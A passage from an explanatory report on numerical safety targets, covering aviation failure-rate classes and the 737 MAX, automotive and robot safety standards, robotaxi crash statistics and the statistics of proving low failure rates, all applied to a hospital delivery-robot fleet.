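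The choice of domain therefore matters as much as the quality of the monitor. A robot can measure the width of a corridor and a reviewer can see a wet floor, but neither can easily tell whether the brakes have lost a tenth of their force or whether staff have stopped waiting for robots to pass. Among the causes of shift that Cheng and colleagues list, a new region or season is easy to write into a declaration and check, while the behaviour of interacting people is much harder to specify and check. A condition that nobody can check adds little protection, because the robot can leave the domain without anyone noticing. A very narrow domain creates a different problem. If 1% of the fleet's deliveries leave it and the monitor catches nine in ten, staff must deal with 90 stopped robots a day.

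The mix of conditions can also change inside the domain, and the likelihood-ratio budget can bound the effect. If visiting hours are part of the domain and grow from 10% to 50% of deliveries, the ratio of 5 raises the inside term to at most 0.005, and the total bound becomes 0.006, or 60 impacts a day. Alternatively, the engineers could measure the failure rate separately for visiting hours and the rest of the day, and use the higher of the two. If all the impacts in training happened during visiting hours, that rate would be 0.01. It is a worse number to publish, but it would hold for any mix of the two, as long as people behave as they did in the tests.

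## Aviation's one-in-a-billion target and what it covers

The hospital's engineers can bound their robot's failure rate within a declared domain, but they still need a scale for judging whether that rate is low enough. Civil aviation has used such a scale for decades. Its best-known figure is one in a billion per flight hour, for failures that would kill several people. But aviation authorities don't apply this figure to mistakes in software, the part of an aircraft that a learned policy most resembles.

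### The severity classes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the scale in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is written for manufacturers of large aircraft. A manufacturer first lists the aircraft's *failure conditions*. These are dangerous states such as the loss of all braking, whatever combination of faults produces them. The worse the effect of a condition, the rarer it has to be:

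| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Occurrences in 100 million flight hours, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |

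The last column corresponds to 2,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours. The exposure is the total hours flown by all aircraft of the type over their whole lives, and the manufacturer divides the predicted number of occurrences by that total.

The FAA makes an exception for failures that can happen only in one phase of flight. Suppose a landing system has a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing on each ten-hour flight. Averaged over the flight, that is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would meet the target. But the FAA divides the probability per flight by one hour instead of ten, so the result is 10⁻⁸ and the system does not meet the target.

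If the hospital used this scale and classed a hard impact as hazardous, its fleet would be allowed to hit one person about every 27 years. Ten impacts a day is about 100,000 times that limit.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The circular traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures should stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

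Adding up the probabilities of every such failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit comes from dividing the total risk equally among failure conditions, just as a planner can divide a mission's risk budget equally among its steps. It therefore applies to each condition separately. If an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes in 100 million flight hours would be ten. With 300 conditions it would be 30, even though each condition would still meet the limit.

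The first two of the three inputs were rough estimates and the third was a convenient assumption. None came from a decision about how many deaths are tolerable. The FAA keeps the resulting number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but that record also reflects the engineering rules that manufacturers follow. The agency states that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

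They are also guidelines rather than strict legal limits. The regulation, which the FAA last amended in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", and the circular suggests 10⁻⁹ as the value for that phrase. A calculated value up to three times higher can still comply. Meeting the guideline provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence", and it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

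### Why a single failure may not be catastrophic

No test programme could fly enough hours to observe a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so engineers calculate it from more frequent failures that they can measure. In one FAA example, the probability that a backup has failed unnoticed is 1 in 1,000 at any given time. If the main component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the probability of losing both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

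The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose 1% of the main component's failures come from a water leak that also disables the backup. Leaks alone then cause 10⁻⁸ double failures per hour, ten times the limit.

The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also requires that no single failure, however improbable, be catastrophic. A part with a failure rate of 10⁻¹² would break this rule if its failure alone could bring down the aircraft. The FAA exempts failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but manufacturers can't use a probability calculation to claim that exemption.

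A chance constraint has no equivalent rule. An optimiser with a violation limit of 10⁻⁹ would choose a design that depends on one extremely reliable part over a redundant design that costs more. If the reliability estimate were wrong, the design would have no other safeguard against an accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The calculation doesn't include the probability of crew errors, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate. Instead, the manufacturer checks whether the crew would notice the problem and could reasonably be expected to respond in time. If so, the analysis counts the response as successful.

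Boeing relied on such a response when it certified the 737 MAX. It had added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS read this angle from one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

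The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control function, in normal flight as major. That class allows a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a single failure may be the cause. The rating depended on pilots countering the movement promptly. According to a congressional investigation published in 2020, Boeing assumed that they would react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. The safety board also found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a false sensor reading, which in the accidents set off several other warnings at the same time.

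Boeing also changed the function during development, raising the limit on how far each activation could move the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

The failure probably happened no more often than Boeing had allowed. Investigators know of three false activations, including one the day before the first crash, from which the crew recovered. The fleet had made roughly half a million flights, or between one and one and a half million flight hours, so the rate was two or three activations per million hours, below the limit of ten for a major condition. Boeing's mistake was classing the condition as only major. Had Boeing classed it as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times lower and the dependence on a single sensor would have broken the rules.

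In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. With that assumption in the original analysis, false MCAS activations at the permitted rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would cause fatal accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the catastrophic limit. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a software change, and the second crash came three months later.

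The 2024 circular emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, as Congress instructed when it reformed aircraft certification in 2020. The circular also tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

### Design errors have no failure rate

The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was wrong. The FAA calls such a mistake an *error* and distinguishes it from a *failure*, in which a component stops working as intended. An error can cause failures but is not assigned a probability in the analysis.

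The distinction exists because hardware and software fail differently. Identical valves wear out at different times, so a spare valve helps and engineers can measure a failure rate. A wrong line of code produces the wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, and so does a second computer running the same code.

Exhaustive testing can find the errors in a simple system. Complex systems have too many possible states to test, so for those the FAA accepts *development assurance*, in which the manufacturer follows prescribed steps to find and correct errors. The steps include checking that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. They are more rigorous when an error could have more severe effects. The main software standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for catastrophic effects to E for none. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model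 Performance*, notes that failure probabilities were deliberately left out of the software guidelines.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ for flight control comes from the safety assessment of the aircraft's systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI, wrongly attributes it to DO-178, which sets requirements for how software is developed. Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for numerical limits on AI than the paper suggests. The paper also reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The MCAS crashes fit that record only because the error was in the requirements, which the software carried out correctly.

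### Whether a learned policy fails at random

A trained policy that no longer learns behaves much like code in that it repeats a mistake, such as taking a glass door for an open corridor, whenever it receives the same sensor readings. A policy that chooses actions at random assigns them the same wrong probabilities each time.

If engineers treat these mistakes as design errors, alpha becomes part of the development process. A record that they trained the robot with alpha at 0.05 could help show that they followed a cautious procedure, but it would not give them a failure rate to multiply with those of the brakes and sensors.

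Pai argues that a learned component can have a failure probability even though its response to each input is fixed, because the inputs arrive at random:

P(failure) = the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the model gets wrong

His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network examines 12 camera images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. Under the safety assessment, the probability that the system misses a sign can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses in 12 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit. The system would still meet the limit with a miss rate of up to about 12.4% per image.

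But successive images of one sign are not independent. Suppose glare hides one sign in a hundred from the network in all 12 images, and the network detects every other sign perfectly. Its average miss rate is 1% per image, far below the 10% limit, but the system misses one sign in a hundred, 50 times its budget. Pai acknowledges the dependence, uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements, and says that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic, dependent data. The per-image limit is therefore a useful design target, but engineers still need to count missed signs.

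Pai notes that such a probability holds only while the distribution of inputs stays the same. In his example, losing the warning counts as minor on the FAA's scale, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots are still watching for signs themselves. A test with tens of thousands of independent signs can show that a system meets a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but not one of 10⁻⁹.

### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

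The industry standards bodies SAE International (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. Their draft treats a learned model as software. According to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a deployed model "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Only the hardware that runs it counts as failing at random. The draft sets performance thresholds for models, so a qualified model may still make some errors, but the draft does not turn those errors into a random failure rate.

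The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It goes no higher than level C, the level for major failure conditions, so manufacturers can't use it where an error could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the first issue in June 2026, while EUROCAE has listed a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard appears not to have been published yet.

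The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own rules. It proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments, and a second proposal would adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

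In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which would extend its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human supervision (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed on 12 August.

EASA comes closer than the draft standard to linking learned models with failure probabilities. Pai reports that the 2024 issue of the concept paper proposed relating a model's performance metrics to the aircraft's numerical safety objectives, but did not explain how to derive one from the other. In a framework outline for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) asks for a clear link between evidence about the model and the aviation safety assessment, but gives no failure probabilities for learned components.

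Developers also have to find their own ways of meeting the agency's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proofs, monitoring during operation and design restrictions each met only some of the objectives.

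## Target failure rates for automated cars and robots

Car and robot makers, like aircraft makers, set limits on hardware failure rates and rely on development processes for software. But an automated car can hit someone even when nothing in it is broken, so some manufacturers and regulators also limit the deaths or injuries that the whole car may cause. These limits are all small hourly rates, but they apply to different events.

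### What the automotive standards count

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sorts hazards into four integrity levels, from A to D. The level depends on how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a driver or another road user could prevent the injury. Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* (2024) gives the typical limit on random hardware failures at level D, the strictest, as 10⁻⁸ per hour, or an average of one failure in 100 million hours across a fleet. The limit covers failures that break a safety requirement, such as never braking hard without reason, even if they don't cause a crash.

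In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which drives in certain conditions while the driver looks away but stays ready to take over. They explain that ISO 26262 covers only departures from the specified behaviour, so hitting a pothole at full speed isn't a malfunction if nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes. The standard also calls for engineers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a camera system that will always miss a few pedestrians.

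ISO 21448 covers these weaknesses, where a sensor or algorithm works as built but isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning and concentrates on training data and tools. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the risk target for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component. ISO 21448 recommends making that conversion but is vague about how.

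An annex to ISO 21448 does give one simple method, which *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) examines. It splits an acceptable rate of harm into four factors:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(no one prevents the collision) × P(severe harm)

Suppose a manufacturer accepts 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from unnecessary hard braking. Another vehicle is close behind in 10% of these events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions kill someone. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives one death per 10,000 braking events, so the car may brake unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours. About 30,000 hours of testing without such an event would demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, whereas testing the death rate directly would take about 300 million hours without a death.

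The shorter test is only as reliable as the estimates of the three probabilities. If unnecessary braking happens mostly in dense traffic, so that another vehicle is close behind half the time, the allowed rate drops to once in 50,000 hours.

### From human drivers to a target

Limits on deaths usually start from the record of human drivers. Fraunhofer's article, which presents a proposal by the safety consultancy exida, calculates that German motorways had 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving from 2014 to 2019. At the assumed average speed of 100 km/h, that is one death per 710 million kilometres. Exida subtracts 10⁻⁸ for hardware failures, which leaves 1.31 × 10⁻⁷ for everything else. It then sets an interim target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for one frequent scenario, another car cutting in.

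Exida simulated that scenario with assumed distributions of speeds and distances, because manufacturers had not released fleet data for publication. The system was far from meeting the target over the full range of traffic conditions, but could meet it when exida restricted conditions such as the speed difference between the cars. Exida therefore proposes that the car monitor surrounding traffic and return supervision to the driver when conditions leave the tested range.

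The European Union gives a similar figure in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. A footnote in the 2022 text gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting such systems on the market. The figure isn't binding, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport in the same operational domain.

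According to guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the figure comes from aggregated EU accident data. These data include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, but under the regulation manufacturers should also consider, where data exist, how competent and careful people drive. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per hour as the average, using them as the benchmark would halve the target. Under the guidance, manufacturers may also consider the public's lower tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles, and tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

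The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026), the changes add technical requirements for cars that park themselves and make larger production series possible.

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation's two main elements as a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence) and a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, which also requires simulated, track and road tests and monitoring after deployment.

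An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, also uses human driving as its baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) points out that Regulation 157, unlike the EU regulation, doesn't tie its risk criteria to the specific operational design domain. This matters because a rate for all motorway driving is a poor benchmark for a system that works only in slow traffic.

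### Positive risk balance and its critics

An automated system has a *positive risk balance* if it causes less harm than the human driving it replaces. In its 2017 report, a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles. The condition is appealing because requiring perfection would allow deaths in crashes that an imperfect system could have prevented.

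In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the automated-vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a lower total isn't enough. They also want manufacturers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving and follow safety standards. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 90 of them in cars and 10 on foot. If automated cars caused 30 deaths in cars and 20 on foot, the total would halve but twice as many pedestrians would die. A manufacturer could detect this by comparing death rates separately for each group, although it takes longer to collect enough data on a small group.

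Separate rates wouldn't show whether a manufacturer had been negligent. A car that drove through red lights could still have fewer crashes than the average driver, but most people would expect its manufacturer to fix the fault. One serious event can also outweigh a good average. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in 2024.

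### BMW's acceptance criterion

BMW's system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues define its acceptable risk by a positive risk balance at three levels: injuries of any severity, injuries that are severe or fatal, and deaths. At every level, the system must satisfy

k × system's injury rate < human injury rate

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. They illustrate this with invented statistics of 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. The human rate of severe or fatal injuries is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With k at 2, the system's rate would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸. The system's rate excludes crashes that other road users cause and the system can't prevent, so a fair human benchmark would have to exclude comparable crashes.

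The engineers then list hazard scenarios and estimate the injury rate from each:

injury rate = rate of the scenario × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

In one example with illustrative numbers, a tree falls in front of the car about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts, the rate of severe injuries is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the engineers accept the risk. In another example, the sensors can't realistically achieve the failure rate required for automatic lane changes, so the engineers remove the feature.

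In the third example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. The automated car meets this situation once in 50 hours. If it doesn't react, it always collides, and a tenth of the collisions are fatal. The engineers allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this scenario, so the probability of a wrong reaction can be at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Estimating such a low probability by testing the whole car would take about two million successful encounters, or 100 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours.

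### Three sensors and 1,000 encounters

BMW's engineers reduce testing by measuring each sensor separately. In Werling and colleagues' example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two.

A count of zero misses doesn't prove that a sensor never fails, so they estimate each probability as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2). This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, and if they miss independently, the probability is

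p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Knowing the design therefore cuts the required data by a factor of about 100. The result is an average estimate, not an upper bound. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 272,000 black-box encounters without a failure.

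The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume because the sensors work on different physical principles. Suppose road spray makes two of the sensors miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000. This alone would raise the failure probability by 10⁻⁴, to about ten times the estimate. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case, so the engineers would probably not notice. In the partly blocked lane, the probability of this fault would be 200 times the allowed 5 × 10⁻⁷.

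Werling and colleagues make this assumption only for a first analysis. Their full framework includes a separate analysis of dependence, and they train the neural networks for the three sensors on independent datasets. They then simulate each hazard scenario many times. Each run draws traffic conditions and sensor errors from distributions fitted to data, determines whether the car collides, and estimates the injury. If the total injury rate across all scenarios meets the acceptance criterion, BMW can release the system. After release, BMW monitors the cars and can switch off the function on particular stretches of road.

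The framework assigns probabilities to a neural network's missed detections, while the draft aviation standard for machine learning treats a model as either qualified or not. But the framework doesn't assign probabilities to software bugs. Werling and colleagues say that no statistical method for validating software reliability is widely accepted, so they rely on the processes in ISO 26262. The calculated injury rate therefore doesn't include injuries caused by bugs or by any hazard scenario that the engineers failed to list.

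### A budget for each severity of harm

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose a way to set requirements without listing every dangerous situation. They argue that the number of situations is practically infinite and that an automated car's own driving partly determines which ones it meets. For example, a car that slows down near parked vehicles will need to brake hard less often. Engineers who took the frequency of hard braking as given would therefore be assuming part of the behaviour they were trying to prove safe.

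The method starts with a budget, the *quantitative risk norm*, that sets a maximum frequency for each severity of harm. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types that don't overlap, such as collisions with pedestrians above and below a certain speed. Each type becomes a safety goal with its own maximum frequency. For each severity, the contributions from all types must add up to less than the budget. In aviation, by contrast, the limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately.

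For the hospital robot, suppose the budget allows one serious injury per million robot-hours. A hard impact seriously injures someone 5% of the time, and a light contact does so 0.1% of the time. The requirement is then

0.05 × hard impacts per hour + 0.001 × light contacts per hour ≤ 10⁻⁶

The engineers could allow one hard impact per 100,000 hours and one light contact per 2,000 hours, with each type using half the budget. The existing robots have one hard impact per 100 hours, and these impacts alone use 500 times the whole budget.

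*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses such a norm to set a car's speed. It divides the allowed accident rate by the rate of dangerous events the car encounters to get the maximum probability of an impact per event. If the norm allows one serious pedestrian accident in 100 million hours and someone steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours, that maximum is 10⁻⁵. Near a school where people step out ten times as often, the maximum is 10⁻⁶, and the car has to drive slowly enough to meet it.

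Warg and colleagues leave the values of the budget to society and industry, and state that the numbers in their examples are invented.

### Counting failures over a whole fleet

A rate that seems negligible for one car can still produce an accident somewhere in a fleet. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk* (2025) presents a proposal called *effectively no fleet incidents*, which starts from this problem. Take a driver-assistance system with a rate of 10⁻⁹ critical events per hour, in 100,000 cars that each use it for 1,000 hours. The fleet's exposure is 100 million hours, so the expected number of events is 0.1 and the probability of at least one is

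1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The proposal would make this probability so small that nobody expects a critical event during the product's lifetime. A probability of 1% would require a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The proposal counts violations of safety goals instead of deaths, and gives less weight to less critical ones. In one version, a violation at level D counts fully, and a violation at each lower level counts a tenth as much as one at the level above.

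This standard suits malfunctions in cars that people still drive. For a system that replaces the driver, it can conflict with a positive risk balance. At the German motorway rate, human drivers would cause about 14 deaths in 100 million hours of driving. A system with a rate of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour would cause one on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. A manufacturer that held the system back to avoid any fleet incident would fail to save about 13 lives. The target also becomes stricter as sales grow, even though a larger fleet doesn't increase the risk to any one passenger.

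### What robotaxis have achieved

The largest public record of driverless cars comes from Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where its cars drive:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
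| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for three crashes is about 0.03 per million miles, still far below the benchmark. The count could rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human benchmark for all injuries, but not to the other two benchmarks.

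The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% in Waymo's own analysis. The overall reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The institute's *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

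IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Waymo's results don't apply to another company's cars, and they may not apply to later versions of Waymo's own software.

Waymo's driving record is still short for checking whether its taxis meet a limit on deaths. If the taxis average 20 miles an hour, the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals one death per 200 million miles. A fleet exactly at that limit would average 1.4 deaths over the miles Waymo has driven, with a one-in-four chance of none.

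With so few deaths, the choice of which to count can determine the result. The news report *Data* (2026) describes the only death in US federal reports of Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car whose driver fled. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, but BMW's criterion would probably exclude this one.

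### Limits for robots

Robot standards put numerical limits on safety functions, such as stopping when a person enters a protected area. ISO 13849 defines five performance levels by the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that stop the function from protecting people. The hospital's 100 robots work 365,000 hours a year in total, so the limits allow the following numbers of failures:

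| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hospital fleet, failures per year at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 37 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.037 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, generally required level d and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions and allows lower levels for small, slow robots that can't exert much force. It also limits how hard a robot may press against different parts of the body when it shares a workspace with people. These limits reduce the harm from contact but don't require contact to be rare. The limit for sustained force on the chest, for example, is 140 newtons.

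A level d rating for the hospital robot's emergency stop would cover its laser scanner, safety controller and brakes. At the highest failure rate level d allows, the stop would fail dangerously about once in 2.7 years across the fleet. The learned policy has no performance level and causes 3,650 hard impacts a year. The rating does not show that the stop would prevent those impacts, because a scanner mounted at ankle height can miss an outstretched arm even when it works perfectly. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of weakness in cars.

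Humanoid robots present a further problem because a standing humanoid falls when its power is cut, whereas an industrial arm stops. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. An IEEE study group recommended work on how to classify humanoids, measure their stability and assess their interaction with people.

A manufacturer could calculate a robot's target fall rate from the harm that falls cause. Suppose it accepts one serious injury per million hours, someone is within reach of the robot 10% of the time, and a fall near a person seriously injures them 5% of the time. The robot could fall at most once in 5,000 hours. That rate would have to include falls caused by the emergency stop. If the stop activates mainly when someone comes close, the 10% figure would be much too low for those falls.

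## Working back from a target failure rate to training parameters

The hospital can work back in the same way from an acceptable rate of harm to its robots' training settings. Suppose it accepts one hard impact per million robot-hours. Its 100 robots work 365,000 hours a year, so they would hit someone hard about once in 2.7 years, compared with ten times a day now. At ten deliveries an hour, the limit is

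10⁻⁶ / 10 = 10⁻⁷ hard impacts per delivery

The present policy's failure probability of 0.001 is 10,000 times higher. The engineers don't expect training alone to close that gap, so they also plan to fit a protective stop, a separate device that brakes the robot when it is about to hit someone. The calculation uses these numbers:

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable hard impacts | 10⁻⁶ per robot-hour | Chosen by the hospital |
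| Deliveries per robot-hour | 10 | Assumed, easy to check in the robots' logs |
| Acceptable hard impacts | 10⁻⁷ per delivery | Calculated |
| Failures of the protective stop | 1 in 1,000 demands | Assumed |
| Policy failures that also disable the stop | None at first, then 1% | Assumed |
| Acceptable policy failures | 10⁻⁴ per delivery | Calculated |

### The rule of three

The engineers could first try to show by testing that the policy meets the target without a stop. If each delivery fails independently with probability p, the probability of n deliveries without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, they can rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

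(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. Therefore

n ≈ 3/p, or p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, and the same formula gave the 2,995 deliveries needed for a budget of 0.001. A robotics team that runs 50 test episodes without a failure can claim only that the failure rate is below about 6%. For the hospital's target of 10⁻⁷, the engineers would need 30 million deliveries without an impact, which would take the whole fleet more than eight years. A single impact during the test would raise that number to 47 million.

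*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applies this formula to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive.

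*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list, includes an objection to the assumed fleet size: 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Large fleets collect data much faster. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the required 275 million, and the company now has about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). But those cars were already in public service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release. The miles were also not free of deaths, and counting only the motorcyclist's death described earlier would raise the required distance from 275 to 435 million miles.

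### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Aviation targets are even stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

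Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. A robot developer who retrains a policy on each failure found in testing may face the same diminishing returns.

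Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the assessor's earlier beliefs. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

after T hours without a failure. When t equals T, the probability is one half. If the hospital's fleet completed its first day without an impact, this assessor would give only even odds of a second such day.

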